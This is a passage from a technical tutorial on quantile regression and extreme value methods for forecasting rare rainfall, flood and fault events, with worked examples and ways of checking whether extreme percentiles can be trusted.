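A network with a separate output for each percentile can forecast a lower percentile above a higher one, a fault called quantile crossing. If the P90 output is 45 mm and the P95 output is 40 mm, the forecast gives a 10% chance of more than 45 mm but only a 5% chance of more than 40 mm, which implies a probability of −5% for rain between 40 and 45 mm. Crossing happens because each output has its own estimation error, which is often larger than the gap between neighbouring percentiles.

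Predicted percentiles can cross very often. *Random Forest-Informed Cellular Automaton for Large-Scale Wildfire Spread Modelling* (2026) compared several sets of inputs over three fire years. With the ecological zone added as an input, P95 came out below P90 in 56–78% of cases. With a different set, which included previous growth, this happened in only 3–5% of cases, but the percentiles were still unreliable. The range from P90 to P95 should contain 5% of outcomes. It contained 1–2% with the ecological zone and 7–13% with previous growth.

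The simplest remedy is to sort the outputs after training. Sorting never increases the total quantile loss if all levels have equal weight. The loss of a forecast q at level τ is τ(y − q), plus the amount, if any, by which q exceeds y. If the P90 output a is larger than the P95 output b, exchanging them leaves their total excess over y unchanged and lowers the sum of the τ(y − q) terms by (0.95 − 0.90) × (a − b). In the example, the loss falls by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, whatever the value of y. Sorting restores a possible distribution, but the two numbers are as imprecise as before. A later section covers Najafi and colleagues' test of sorting in their rainfall network.

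Other remedies act during training. Brettin and Zanna add a penalty equal to the amount by which each output exceeds the output for the next higher percentile, times a constant that the modeller chooses. The crossed pair above adds 5 times the constant, and ordered outputs add nothing. The penalty discourages crossing but cannot rule it out.

A network can also predict the lowest percentile and then a series of positive steps up to the others. Each step has the form log(1 + eʰ), which is positive for any number h, so the percentiles cannot cross. But P95 then becomes the sum of a starting value and eighteen steps, and their errors can build up.

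*A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) describes a stricter form of the penalty and tests it on students' test scores. Its training algorithm raises the penalty whenever progress stalls, until the remaining violations are below about one millionth.

Brettin and Zanna compared three of these designs on artificial data, for which they knew the true quantiles. They used three datasets with 10,000 training samples each and trained every design 100 times from different random starting points.

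| Design | Crossing | Accuracy of the quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Separate outputs, no penalty | More than 25% of samples in one dataset | Good |
| Separate outputs with penalty | Less than 3% of samples in the same dataset | Similar, slightly better on average |
| Positive steps | None | Generally worse |

In another dataset, about 20% of the networks trained without a penalty had crossings, compared with two of the 100 trained with it. The comparison left out sorting the predicted quantiles, which would have removed every crossing from the networks without a penalty and lowered their loss without extra training.

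### Temperatures and satellite rain

On real data, Brettin and Zanna compared their penalised network with linear quantile regression and with the bell-curve network. At each of 1,501 weather stations, they estimated the daily maximum temperature from the same day's air pressure at sea level and the heights of two pressure surfaces above the station. Because the inputs come from the same day as the temperature, the comparison tests how well the models estimate the shape of the distribution, not how well they forecast. They trained on 1960–2010, used 2011–2015 to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2016–2020.

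| Compared with | Stations where the quantile network had the lower CRPS | Stations where the difference was statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear quantile regression | 1,477 (98%) | 950 (63%) |
| Bell-curve network | 836 (56%) | 19 (1%) |

The linear model does worse because the relationship between temperature and pressure is curved. The near-tie with the bell curve is less conclusive, since each station had fewer than 1,900 test days, which makes small differences hard to detect. With artificial data, Brettin and Zanna sometimes needed about 1,000 samples to reject a forecast distribution they knew was wrong.

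The quantile network was also better calibrated than the bell-curve network at 278 of 350 stations in North and South America. But chance could explain its remaining calibration errors at only 55 stations, compared with 11 for the bell-curve network.

On satellite rainfall data, with 176,224 training samples and 22,028 test samples, the quantile network still performed best even on random test subsets of 500. The bell-curve network and linear quantile regression both had a worse CRPS than a squared-error network that predicted a single number. A probabilistic forecast whose distribution has the wrong shape can therefore score worse than a single-number forecast.

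None of these tests covers the rare events that matter for the chemical plant. A modeller can estimate P92 by interpolating between P90 and P95, but cannot interpolate beyond P95 because it was the highest output.

### How few extreme days there are

In ten years of daily data (3,650 days), rain should exceed a correct P90 on about 365 days, P99 on about 36 and P99.9 on about 4. With only about 4 exceedances, the P99.9 estimate depends largely on chance. For exponentially distributed rain, the error formula from the second section simplifies to the mean times √(τ / (n(1 − τ))), where n is the number of similar days. For a high percentile, this is roughly the mean divided by the square root of n(1 − τ), the expected number of exceedances. With 1,000 similar days, the error is about a tenth of the mean at P90, where 100 exceedances are expected, and about equal to the mean at P99.9, where one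 is expected.

Beyond that point the estimate is biased as well as noisy, because minimising quantile loss cannot give an estimate higher than the largest observation. Pasche and Engelke showed this bias by drawing samples of 1,000 values and averaging over 100 trials. Above the 99.9% level, where a sample has less than one expected exceedance, the estimates were clearly too low.

*Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (Vidagbandji, Berred and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Ordinary quantile regression works if the expected number of exceedances keeps growing with the sample, but breaks down if that number stays finite, as can happen when forecasters use more data to estimate ever rarer events.

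The shortage of exceedances is worse when the percentile depends on inputs. With ten years of daily data, a network would have to learn how P99.9 varies with the season, the soil and the flow upstream from about four days above it. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in their review, *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, that flexible models make almost no assumptions about how the data arose, so their predictions are arbitrary where data are missing. Holding out some days to compare models does not solve the problem, because the held-out days contain even fewer exceedances.

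### Extending the tail with extreme value theory

The remedy is to learn a moderately high percentile from quantile loss and use a formula for everything above it. The formula comes from a theorem that Engelke and colleagues liken to the central limit theorem. Averages of many values tend towards a bell curve, whatever the values' own distribution. In the same way, the amounts by which outcomes go beyond a high threshold tend, under weak conditions, towards a generalized Pareto distribution. If u is the threshold, then

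P(Y > y, given Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(y − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ (sigma) sets the typical size of the excess in millimetres. The shape ξ (xi) sets how fast the probabilities shrink:

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit.
- If ξ is zero, the tail is exponential.
- If ξ is negative, the tail ends at a finite maximum, u − σ/ξ.

Suppose the threshold is the quantile at level τ₀. The total chance of exceeding y is 1 − τ₀ times the probability above. Setting this equal to 1 − τ and solving for y gives the quantile at any higher level τ:

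Q(τ) = u + (σ/ξ) × [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

When ξ is zero, this becomes u + σ × ln((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ)).

In this example, P90 is 50 mm on a given day, the scale is 15 mm and the shape is 0.2. Values above P99 are ten times rarer than values above P90, so P99 is 50 + (15/0.2) × (10^0.2 − 1) = 93.9 mm. Values above P99.9 are a hundred times rarer than values above P90, so P99.9 is 50 + (15/0.2) × (100^0.2 − 1) = 163.4 mm. The table repeats the calculation for other shapes.

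| Shape | P99 | P99.9 | P99.99 | Chance of more than 150 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 93.9 mm | 163.4 mm | 273.6 mm | 1 in 690 |
| 0 | 84.5 mm | 119.1 mm | 153.6 mm | 1 in 7,900 |
| −0.2 | 77.7 mm | 95.1 mm | 106.2 mm | none |

All three tails have the same P90 and scale, but because their shapes differ, P99 varies by about 16 mm across the three and P99.99 by 167 mm. A small error in the shape therefore has little effect on percentiles near the threshold but a large effect on those far from it.

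The tail model also gives the average severity of events above the threshold, which a single quantile does not. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ), so on days above P90 the rain averages 68.8 mm if the shape ξ is 0.2 and 65 mm if it is zero.

Its main advantage is that all 365 exceedances of P90 help to estimate P99.9, instead of only the four days above P99.9. To work out how much this helps, we assume 3,650 independent days with the distribution in the table's first row and apply the standard large-sample error formulas to the P99.9 of 163.4 mm.

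| Method | Typical error of P99.9 |
|---|---|
| Quantile loss alone | 20 mm |
| Pareto tail, estimating scale and shape | 15 mm |
| Pareto tail, estimating scale with the shape known | 7 mm |

The gain is modest if the shape has to be estimated from the same ten years of data, and large if the shape is already known. This is why many modellers let the scale vary with the weather but assume one shape for all days, or estimate the shape from many places together. They also don't simply raise the threshold to make the theorem's approximation more accurate, because a threshold of P99 would leave only 36 exceedances for estimating both parameters.

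### Floods on the Aare

Pasche and Engelke's forecasts for the Aare at Bern, which the first section introduced, came from two networks in sequence.

1. A recurrent network, which reads the preceding ten days in order, learned the P80 of the next day's flow from quantile loss.
2. They kept only the days on which the flow exceeded this P80, together with the size of each excess z.
3. A second, much smaller recurrent network learned the scale and shape that fitted those excesses best. Its loss was log σ + (1 + 1/ξ) log(1 + ξz/σ), which is smallest on average at the true scale and shape.
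4. The quantile formula then gave any higher percentile, or the chance of exceeding any level, for the next day.

The 10,349 training days contain only about ten exceedances of P99.9, but about 2,070 of P80.

Several details kept the training stable. The second network received the P80 forecasts as an extra input, which improved accuracy in the researchers' simulations and also helped rival methods. It learned σ(1 + ξ) instead of σ, because errors in the scale and the shape otherwise affect each other. The researchers also suggest limiting the shape to a range such as −0.5 to 0.7, which prevents absurd values early in training. The P80 forecasts should come from a model that did not train on the same days, since an overfitted threshold would distort the excesses.

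P80 is a low threshold by the standards of extreme value theory, but it gave the smallest errors of the thresholds they tried in a simulation with 7,000 days and known true quantiles. They explain that the network has to learn how the tail changes with the inputs, which takes more data than fitting a single tail, and that a flexible network can compensate for some of the formula's inaccuracy. In the same simulation, their method had smaller errors than the other methods at high percentiles, and the difference grew as the percentiles became rarer.

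The real river's true quantiles are unknown, so the evidence is less direct. Pasche and Engelke tried a simple warning rule on the test years, 1958 to 2014. The rule issues a warning when the forecast chance of exceeding the old 100-year level reaches about 0.3%, a hundred times its everyday value. The river exceeded that level in four separate episodes, and the rule gave a warning before each one. It produced about 1.3 warnings a year.

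That is roughly 74 warnings for four floods, so about 95% were false. By the cost rule, acting on such warnings is worthwhile for anyone who can prevent the loss for less than about 5% of its size. Four floods are too few to establish a hit rate, and the factor of a hundred was only an illustration, but the result shows that the network identified dangerous days decades after its training data ended.

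Conformal prediction sets the width of a forecast range from a model's errors on held-out days, and guarantees that the range contains the outcome as often as stated, on average. A 99.9% range needs at least 999 held-out days. With fewer, only an infinitely wide range satisfies the guarantee. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) uses a generalized Pareto tail to obtain finite ranges and applies the method to flood risk. The guarantee then depends on the tail model being right.

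### Faults in electricity networks

*Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks* provides the clearest measurement of what a tail model adds. The researchers forecast the daily number of faults in districts of a British electricity company. They use quantile regression for ordinary days and, above a level between P75 and P95 chosen separately for each district, a version of the generalized Pareto distribution for whole numbers. The distribution's scale varies with the weather, and its shape is constant.

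They first simulated faults from a known distribution 1,000 times. The table gives each method's average error for a light tail with a shape parameter of zero.

| Percentile | True value, on average | Error of quantile regression alone | Error with the Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| P95 | 14.5 faults | 2.20 | 2.03 |
| P99 | 18.6 | 3.52 | 2.14 |
| P99.9 | 24.3 | 14.18 | 2.69 |
| P99.99 | 30.1 | 60.07 | 3.91 |

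The tail model makes little difference at P95, but at P99.99 the error of quantile regression alone is twice as large as the quantity it estimates. A third method, which described the whole range of faults with one formula, had the smallest errors at most of the ordinary percentiles but an error of 22.68 at P99.9. This happened because the many ordinary days determined the formula's fit, even in the tail.

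The simulation favours the combined model because the artificial data had the same two-part structure as the model, and the researchers gave it the true changeover level. The real data are a harder test, covering ten districts from 2010 to 2024, with one year at a time left out for testing. On the windiest fifth of days, the forecasts were reliable in most districts, but in districts with few faults the P25 forecasts were poorly calibrated because so many days had no faults.

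The company sorts days into green, amber and red by number of faults. The forecast shows red if the chance of a red day is more than 20%, which is the same as checking whether P80 has reached the red threshold. In most districts, adding the Pareto tail gave better colour probabilities than quantile regression alone. In Central & Fife, Mid Cheshire and Wirral, the model with the tail was worse at separating red days from the rest, but red days are so rare there that a few cases could explain this.

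Engineers at the company have used the forecasts since October 2024. They reported that the forecasts shortened power cuts and helped them prepare for storms. The paper gives no figures for these benefits, so the trial is evidence that the forecasts are usable but does not measure their accuracy.

### A weak comparison on forest fires

El Bernoussi and El Arrouchi (2025), in *A simulation study comparing statistical approaches for estimating extreme quantile regression*, compared Pasche and Engelke's network with a Bayesian regression for extremes by de Carvalho and colleagues. They applied both to fires in the Fez-Meknes region of Morocco, using the highest yearly temperature at five places as inputs. The network's root mean squared error was 2.27 fires, and the Bayesian regression's was 35.55.

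The comparison can't show which method is better, despite the large gap. The training set had only 203 observations, and the yearly temperatures in it take only about thirty different values. The network forecast the 95% level, whereas the calculation for the Bayesian method used 99%. Squared error against observed fires is also the wrong way to score forecasts of a high percentile. The paper also describes the Bayesian method as "more effective" in one passage and the network as superior in others.

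The study's simulations have a similar problem. The Bayesian method's error was exactly 755.18 in two different scenarios, while the network's was 0.04 and 0.03. A more than 10,000-fold difference suggests a mismatch in scale or set-up more than a difference in skill. The study shows that the network can run on fire data, but it gives little reason to prefer it.

### What the tail model assumes

Engelke and colleagues stress that data alone provide no information about regions without data, so any guarantee there depends on assumptions. For the generalized Pareto tail, these assumptions concern the threshold, the shape, the days and the inputs.

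The threshold must be high enough for the formula to hold. The theorem applies to nearly all familiar distributions, but it doesn't give the height required. In practice, modellers raise the threshold step by step and look for a range where the estimated shape parameter stays the same, because a true generalized Pareto tail keeps the same shape parameter above every higher threshold.

*Extreme-value forest fire prediction* (2026) criticizes an American wildfire model for using a single threshold for all places, since a burned area that is extreme in one region may be ordinary in another. A conditional P80, as on the Aare, avoids this problem by adapting to each day and place. Abbas, Ahmad and Ahmad (2025), in *Modeling zero-inflated precipitation extremes*, avoid choosing a threshold by using one formula for dry days, ordinary rain and extremes. The current version of their model describes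 a site's daily rain without any inputs, so it gives calm and stormy days the same distribution.

The shape must be stable and not too large. When it is 0.5 or more, the variance is infinite and a few enormous events can disrupt training. *Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) addresses this problem in a record of more than 10,000 American wildfires by modelling the square root of the burned area, which halves the shape. Squaring a forecast quantile recovers the original scale. A logarithm would have made the tail lighter still, but converting back requires an exponential, which magnifies any error.

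Days are rarely independent. One flood can keep a river above its threshold for a week, and those seven exceedances contain much less information than seven separate floods would. The 15 mm figure calculated above therefore underestimates the error for most rivers. Vidagbandji and colleagues prefer to model the maximum of each block of time, such as a year, because this tolerates dependence within the block and works when only yearly maxima are available. However, it leaves most of the data unused.

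The tail formula can estimate a flow higher than any on record, but only if the inputs resemble ones in the training data. If the rainfall is heavier than any the network has seen, the P80 and the scale are both guesses, and their errors affect every higher percentile. Engelke and colleagues treat extreme inputs as a separate problem that needs further assumptions. The river can also behave differently in a larger flood. Water that overflows its banks upstream may never reach the gauge, which limits the measured flow in a way that data from smaller floods would not show.

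## Checking whether the percentiles can be trusted on extreme days

A tail model always outputs a value for P99.9, even if that value is wrong. A few years of records are enough to check a P90, but the same check on a P99.9 would take centuries. Some popular ways of judging forecasts on extreme days also favour bad forecasts.

### Counting exceedances

Rain should exceed a correct P90 on about 36 of 365 days. If the exceedances are independent, their number has a standard deviation of √(365 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 6, so a reliable forecast will usually have between 25 and 48. A count of 60 would be strong evidence of a fault. At higher percentiles, exceedances soon become too rare for a year's count to be informative.

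| Percentile | Expected exceedances in a year | Standard deviation | Record needed to measure the rate to within about 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| P90 | 36.5 | 5.7 | 2.5 years |
| P99 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 27 years |
| P99.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 274 years |

If a daily P99.9 rainfall forecast is correct, the chance of a whole year without an exceedance is 69%. If the forecast is so low that rain exceeds it three times as often as it should, that chance is still 33%, so a year without an exceedance is very weak evidence that the forecast is correct.

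Pooling data from a hundred stations provides 36,500 station-days a year and about 36 expected exceedances of P99.9. One large storm can cause a dozen of them, so pooling helps less than it would if the exceedances were independent.

At a single place, exceedances of a correct next-day forecast are independent from one day to the next, even if the weather is not. The forecast already takes yesterday's rain into account, so the chance of exceeding P90 is 10% whatever happened yesterday. If exceedances come in runs of several days, the model is probably reacting too slowly. Runs are less suspicious in forecasts for several days ahead, because the forecaster doesn't yet know the most recent errors.

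If a day has a 95% chance of no rain, the correct P90 is 0 mm, and rain exceeds it on only 5% of such days rather than the usual 10%. To correct for this, each outcome can be converted to its level in the forecast distribution, called its probability integral transform (PIT). An outcome equal to the forecast's 0.7 quantile has a PIT of 0.7. For a dry day, *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) uses a random number between 0 and the forecast chance of no rain, which brings the share of PITs above 0.9 back to 10%. If the forecast is reliable at every level, the PITs spread evenly between 0 and 1, so one histogram checks all the percentiles.

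### Counting again within groups

Forecasts can have the right total number of exceedances and still contain large errors. Suppose that 75% of days at the example's location are like the calm day from the first section, 20% are like the running example and 5% are like the stormy day. Rain then exceeds 15 mm, the climatological 90th percentile, on exactly one day in ten. A forecaster who issues 15 mm as the P90 every morning will pass a check of the overall count, but the exceedances will be spread very unevenly across the three kinds of day.

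| Type of day | Days in a year | Days with more than 15 mm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm day | 274 | 0 | 0% |
| Running example | 73 | 20 | 27% |
| Stormy day | 18 | 17 | 91% |

On stormy days, rain exceeds the forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. A careful check therefore counts these cases separately by season, place, lead time and forecast level. The groups should depend only on what the forecaster knew at the time, because grouping by what happened afterwards makes good forecasts look bad.

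A small group of days can reveal only large errors in a percentile. If the P90 is correct, about two of eighteen stormy days should exceed it, with a standard deviation of 1.3. A year's data would therefore expose a failure as large as the 17 exceedances in the table, but probably not an exceedance rate of 20%. If we test twenty groups, about one will look faulty by chance.

Forecasts with the right overall coverage are also hard to rank by sharpness, the narrowness of the range between P10 and P90. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (2025) points out that if forecasts are calibrated only overall, the width of this range has no direct connection with accuracy.

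### The quantile reliability diagram

A quantile reliability diagram shows whether a forecast percentile is right at each forecast value. For the P90, the horizontal axis shows the forecast, and the vertical axis shows the 90th percentile of the rain that fell on days with about that forecast. If the forecast is reliable, the points lie on the diagonal. If the forecast P90 was 65 mm on a group of days and the 90th percentile of their rainfall was 130 mm, the point lies far above the diagonal because the forecast was much too low.

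The difficulty is to decide which days have "about that forecast". Sorting the forecasts into bins makes the diagram depend on the choice of bins. Gneiting and Resin let the data form the groups, assuming only that higher forecasts go with higher outcomes. Their method works as follows:

1. Sort the days by forecast, and treat each day as a group of its own.
2. Calculate the required quantile of the outcomes in each group.
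3. If a group's quantile is higher than that of the next group, merge the two and recalculate.
4. Stop when the quantiles no longer fall from one group to the next.

Suppose the median forecasts on five days were 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50 mm, and the outcomes were 2, 12, 6, 40 and 35 mm. The outcomes 12 and 6 are in the wrong order, so their days merge into a group with a median of 6, the lower of the two middle values. The days with 40 and 35 merge into a group with a median of 35. The diagram then pairs the five forecasts with 2, 6, 6, 35 and 35 mm.

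Real diagrams need far more days, especially for a P90, since the 90th percentile of a group of five is its largest member. They should also include a band showing the range around the diagonal that chance alone would produce if the forecast were reliable. The band is usually widest at the highest forecasts, where there are few days.

A forecast can pass this check without being useful. For example, the forecaster who always predicts 15 mm produces a single point, exactly on the diagonal.

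### Scoring against climatology

Quantile loss does distinguish the forecaster who always issues 15 mm from one who can tell a calm day from a storm. The usual summary is a skill score,

skill = 1 − (average loss of the forecast) / (average loss of the climatological quantile).

It is 1 for a forecast that is always exactly right, 0 for one no better than climatology, and negative for one that is worse. Gneiting and Resin also split the average loss into three parts:

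loss = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the loss from using the climatological quantile as the forecast. Miscalibration is how much the loss would fall if we replaced each forecast with the value the reliability diagram pairs it with. Discrimination is how much lower the loss of these corrected forecasts is than the loss of the climatological quantile.

The next table applies this to the mixture of calm, ordinary and stormy days. It compares the climatological forecaster with one who issues the correct P90 for each type of day (2, 45 and 130 mm) and one who always issues half the correct value.

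| Forecast | Days with rain above it | Quantile loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mm every day | 10% | 5.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct P90 | 9% | 2.80 | 0 | 3.14 | 53% |
| Half the correct P90 | 20% | 3.77 | 0.97 | 3.14 | 37% |

Rain exceeds the halved forecasts twice as often as it should, but they are still much more accurate than the perfectly reliable climatological forecast. Someone who saw only their skill of 37% might trust them as they stand. A forecaster who also had the reliability diagram could double the forecasts and gain the remaining 16 points of skill.

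Climatology is an easy baseline to beat, particularly if it ignores the seasons. Gneiting and Resin advise using a stronger reference where one exists. For a new neural network, that could be linear quantile regression or the forecast already in use.

### Judging only the disasters

Scoring a model only on flood days is misleading, though it is a natural thing to do when people ask after a flood whether that day's forecast was any good. We can see the problem in the running example by comparing P90 forecasts of 45 and 120 mm.

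| Outcomes scored | Total loss of 45 mm | Total loss of 120 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Only 45 and 120 mm | 67.5 | 7.5 |
| All eleven | 102.5 | 110 |

The exaggerated forecast appears nine times better on the two wettest outcomes, but the correct P90 scores better over all outcomes, another example of the forecaster's dilemma.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) measured the effect by simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Each of 10,000 outcomes had a predictable part and an unpredictable part with twice the variance. A "perfect" forecaster knew the predictable part and issued the correct distribution. An "unconditional" forecaster issued the overall distribution of outcomes every time. An "extremist" also knew the predictable part but shifted every forecast up by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcome.

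| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The extremist, a simulated forecaster that always predicts far too high, scores best when forecasts are judged only on cases where the outcome was extreme. When Lerch and colleagues made the outcomes more predictable, the ranking was correct even on those cases. Judging forecasts only on extreme cases is therefore more misleading for weather a week ahead than for rain in the next hour, which is easier to predict.

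The same reversal appeared in real forecasts of the American economy from 1985 to 2011. A model whose volatility could change over time had a better CRPS than a simpler one for economic growth four quarters ahead (0.329 against 0.359), but on the worst tenth of quarters it appeared worse (0.970 against 0.870). On quarters with very high inflation, all four models seemed better at forecasting a year ahead than one quarter ahead, which makes no sense.

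It is a mistake to select days by their outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) explains why with a supermarket example. Every item that sold nothing on a given day looks over-forecast, because an item that can sell has positive expected sales and therefore a forecast above zero. The best-selling items look under-forecast for a similar reason. The fair test groups items by forecast, as with rainfall earlier.

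Selecting days by forecast is safe for checking reliability, but it can distort a comparison of two systems. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) describes a hypothetical weather agency that will close system B unless it beats system A at forecasting rain of at least 20 mm in an hour. Both systems forecast the mean, and B's staff see A's forecast before issuing their own.

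- If the agency scores only the hours with heavy observed rain, B's staff should forecast the average of the outcomes above 20 mm, however unlikely those are.
- If it scores hours in which either system forecast heavy rain, they can issue exactly 20 mm whenever they expect that to beat A's forecast. That brings the hour into the contest.
- If it scores only hours in which A forecast heavy rain, A's staff can keep every forecast at or below 19.9 mm, and the contest never takes place.

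### Scores that emphasise extremes without the trap

The remedy is to score every day but count only errors that matter above a threshold. For a whole forecast distribution, the standard tool is the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz.

The simplest weight w(z) is 1 for rainfall levels z above the threshold and 0 below it, so it depends on the level z and not on the outcome y. At each level, the score evaluates the forecast probability that the rainfall will stay at or below z, and the true probability has the best expected score. The true distribution therefore still has the best expected score when only levels above 40 mm count.

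The next table gives the average score above 40 mm for three forecasts of the running example.

| Forecast | Threshold-weighted CRPS |
|---|---|
| The correct distribution | 6.9 |
| No chance of more than 40 mm | 7.7 |
| 120 mm for certain | 72.3 |

The score heavily penalizes the exaggerated forecast. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, it also restored the correct ranking of the three forecasters, with scores of 0.018 for the perfect one, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

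The table's first two rows differ only slightly, though, and a test period without heavy rain would favor the wrong forecaster. On the nine outcomes below 40 mm, the forecaster who ruled out heavy rain scores 0 and the correct one scores 0.8, so the correct forecaster comes out ahead only when heavy rain comes. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in samples of 100 drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. As they raised the threshold, statistical tests based on the weighted score increasingly favored a forecast whose tail was too light. They conclude that weighted scores are generally little better than ordinary ones at detecting which forecast is better. Their reasons for using weighted scores have more to do with emphasizing particular outcomes and ease of interpretation.

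For a single percentile, Taggart offers an equivalent loss. Before calculating the quantile loss, we raise the forecast and the outcome to the threshold if they are below it. Papacharalampous and colleagues use this loss alongside the threshold loss for the mean described earlier. For a forecast q, an outcome y and a threshold θ, its four cases are:

| Case | Loss |
|---|---|
| Forecast and outcome both above θ | the ordinary quantile loss |
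| Forecast above, outcome below (false alarm) | (1 − τ)(q − θ) |
| Forecast below, outcome above (missed extreme) | τ(y − θ) |
| Both below | 0 |

With a threshold of 40 mm and τ = 0.9, the total loss over the eleven outcomes is 72 for a forecast of 45 mm, 76.5 for any forecast of 40 mm or less, and 79.5 for 120 mm. The correct P90, 45 mm, has the lowest loss, and the gap between it and 120 mm is 7.5, the same as under the full quantile loss. Quantile loss adds up the penalties for decisions at every danger level, and the threshold version counts only the penalties for people whose danger level is above 40 mm.

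A loss that emphasizes extreme values can reveal differences that an overall score hides. Taggart simulated two forecasting systems with nearly equal mean squared errors (4.14 and 4.02). Counting only the part above a value of 10, the errors were 3.53 and 1.36. In two years of real forecasts for Sydney, the Bureau of Meteorology's official P90 was better than the automated one on heavy rain one and two days ahead, but its P25 was worse one day ahead. The loss gave full weight only to rainfall above 42 mm, which Sydney exceeds about six times a year, so this comparison is based on roughly a dozen days.

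### Reflective Error

Rouse, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Reflective error*, propose a different measure of performance on extremes. They fit a probability density to the observed values and give each observation a weight of 1 minus its density divided by the peak density. Common values get weights near 0, and rare ones get weights near 1. Then

Reflective Error = √( sum of weighted squared errors / sum of squared errors ).

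A Reflective Error near 1 means that nearly all the error comes from unusual outcomes. In Rouse and colleagues' artificial data, adding errors to the most ordinary points gave a Reflective Error of 0.31, and adding similar errors to the most extreme points gave 0.80, while the root mean squared error barely differed (0.48 and 0.49). Neural networks that simulate two English rivers had values of 0.92 on the Avon and 0.95 on the Exe. The researchers conclude that the networks perform worse around the extremes.

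The weights depend on the observed value, so the forecaster's dilemma applies. In the running example, suppose the weights are simplified to 0 for outcomes up to 12 mm and 1 for outcomes of 20 mm or more. Forecasting the correct mean of 20 mm then gives a Reflective Error of 0.92, the same as for the Avon, while forecasting 120 mm every day gives 0.36. High values are therefore normal for a perfect forecast of skewed data, and a model can lower its Reflective Error by forecasting too high every day.

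Rouse and colleagues say that the measure shows where errors lie, not how large they are, and recommend using it alongside other metrics. It is harmless in that role, but it shouldn't be used to rank models. Rouse and colleagues also use the weights in training, and advise settings that count rare values up to twice as much as common ones. This changes which forecast is best, as Gneiting showed for weighted losses in general. With weights of 1 and 2, the best forecast for the running example rises from 20 to 28.9 mm.

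### Tail calibration

Even a forecast distribution that passes the overall PIT check may be wrong about extremes. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define what it means for the upper tail to be reliable. Above a high threshold t, two conditions must hold:

- **Occurrence.** Outcomes exceed t as often as forecast. Over a test period, the number of days above t, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, should be close to 1.
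- **Severity.** When an outcome does exceed t, it goes as far beyond as forecast. For each such day we calculate (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), the share of the forecast's own exceedances that lie at or below the outcome. These shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

In the mixture of calm, ordinary and stormy days, the correct probabilities of more than 40 mm are 0, 2/11 and 6/11. They add up to about 23 over a year, which is the expected number of days above 40 mm. If 46 days exceed it, the occurrence ratio is 2 and the forecast probabilities are on average half what they should be. For severity, suppose 130 mm falls on a stormy day. Of the six forecast outcomes above 40 mm for that day, five are at or below 130 mm, so the share is 5/6. If most shares were close to 1, rain would be exceeding 40 mm by more than forecast, and the forecasts' tails would be too light.

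Each condition can hold without the other. If a forecaster triples every probability above the threshold, the shape of the tail stays right and only the occurrence ratio shows the fault. If a forecaster issues the right number of high probabilities in a year but on the wrong days, the occurrence ratio is 1 and yet the severity check fails, because the largest outcomes arrive on days when the forecast had a thin tail.

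Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee either condition, because errors on different days can cancel at every percentile and still add up in the tail. In an example adapted from Allen and colleagues, a river's flow is always equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 m³/s. On a random half of the days, a forecaster predicts a uniform distribution from 0 to 200 m³/s, and on the other half a uniform distribution from 100 to 300 m³/s.

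| Forecast issued | Forecast P90 | How often flow exceeds it | Forecast chance of more than 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 180 | 20% | 5% |
| 100 to 300 | 280 | never | 55% |
| Average over all days | | 10% | 30% |

The flow exceeds the forecast P90 on exactly one day in ten, and every other percentile is also right overall. But the true chance that the flow exceeds 190 is 10%, while the average forecast chance is 30%. Checking the percentiles separately for each forecast level would reveal the error. Allen and colleagues proved that if each distribution a forecaster issues is right for the days on which it was issued, the forecaster is also calibrated in the tail.

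A good score doesn't guarantee that the percentiles can be trusted on extreme days either. Brehmer and Strokorb showed in 2019 that, for any proper score, some forecast with the wrong tail scores arbitrarily close to the true distribution. Allen and colleagues extended this result to several scores used together.

They then checked 81,548 one-day rainfall forecasts from 2017 and 2018 at 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical models corrected the European weather centre's ensemble. One assumed a logistic distribution, which has a light tail, and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavy one. Both were much more reliable overall than the raw ensemble, and the logistic model's CRPS was about 1% better than the other model's. However, the logistic model's tail was much too light, and it clearly failed tests of both conditions at 10 and 15 mm. Someone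 who relied on the CRPS and the ordinary calibration check would have chosen the wrong model for heavy rain.

The heavy-tailed model did far better but did not pass every test. At 5, 10 and 15 mm, the p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. A low p-value means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch. The tests treat all cases as independent, but neighbouring stations share storms, so the tests overstate the evidence against every model. The highest threshold, 15 mm, is only about the 99.5th percentile of daily rain at these stations, far less than the amount that would cause a flood.

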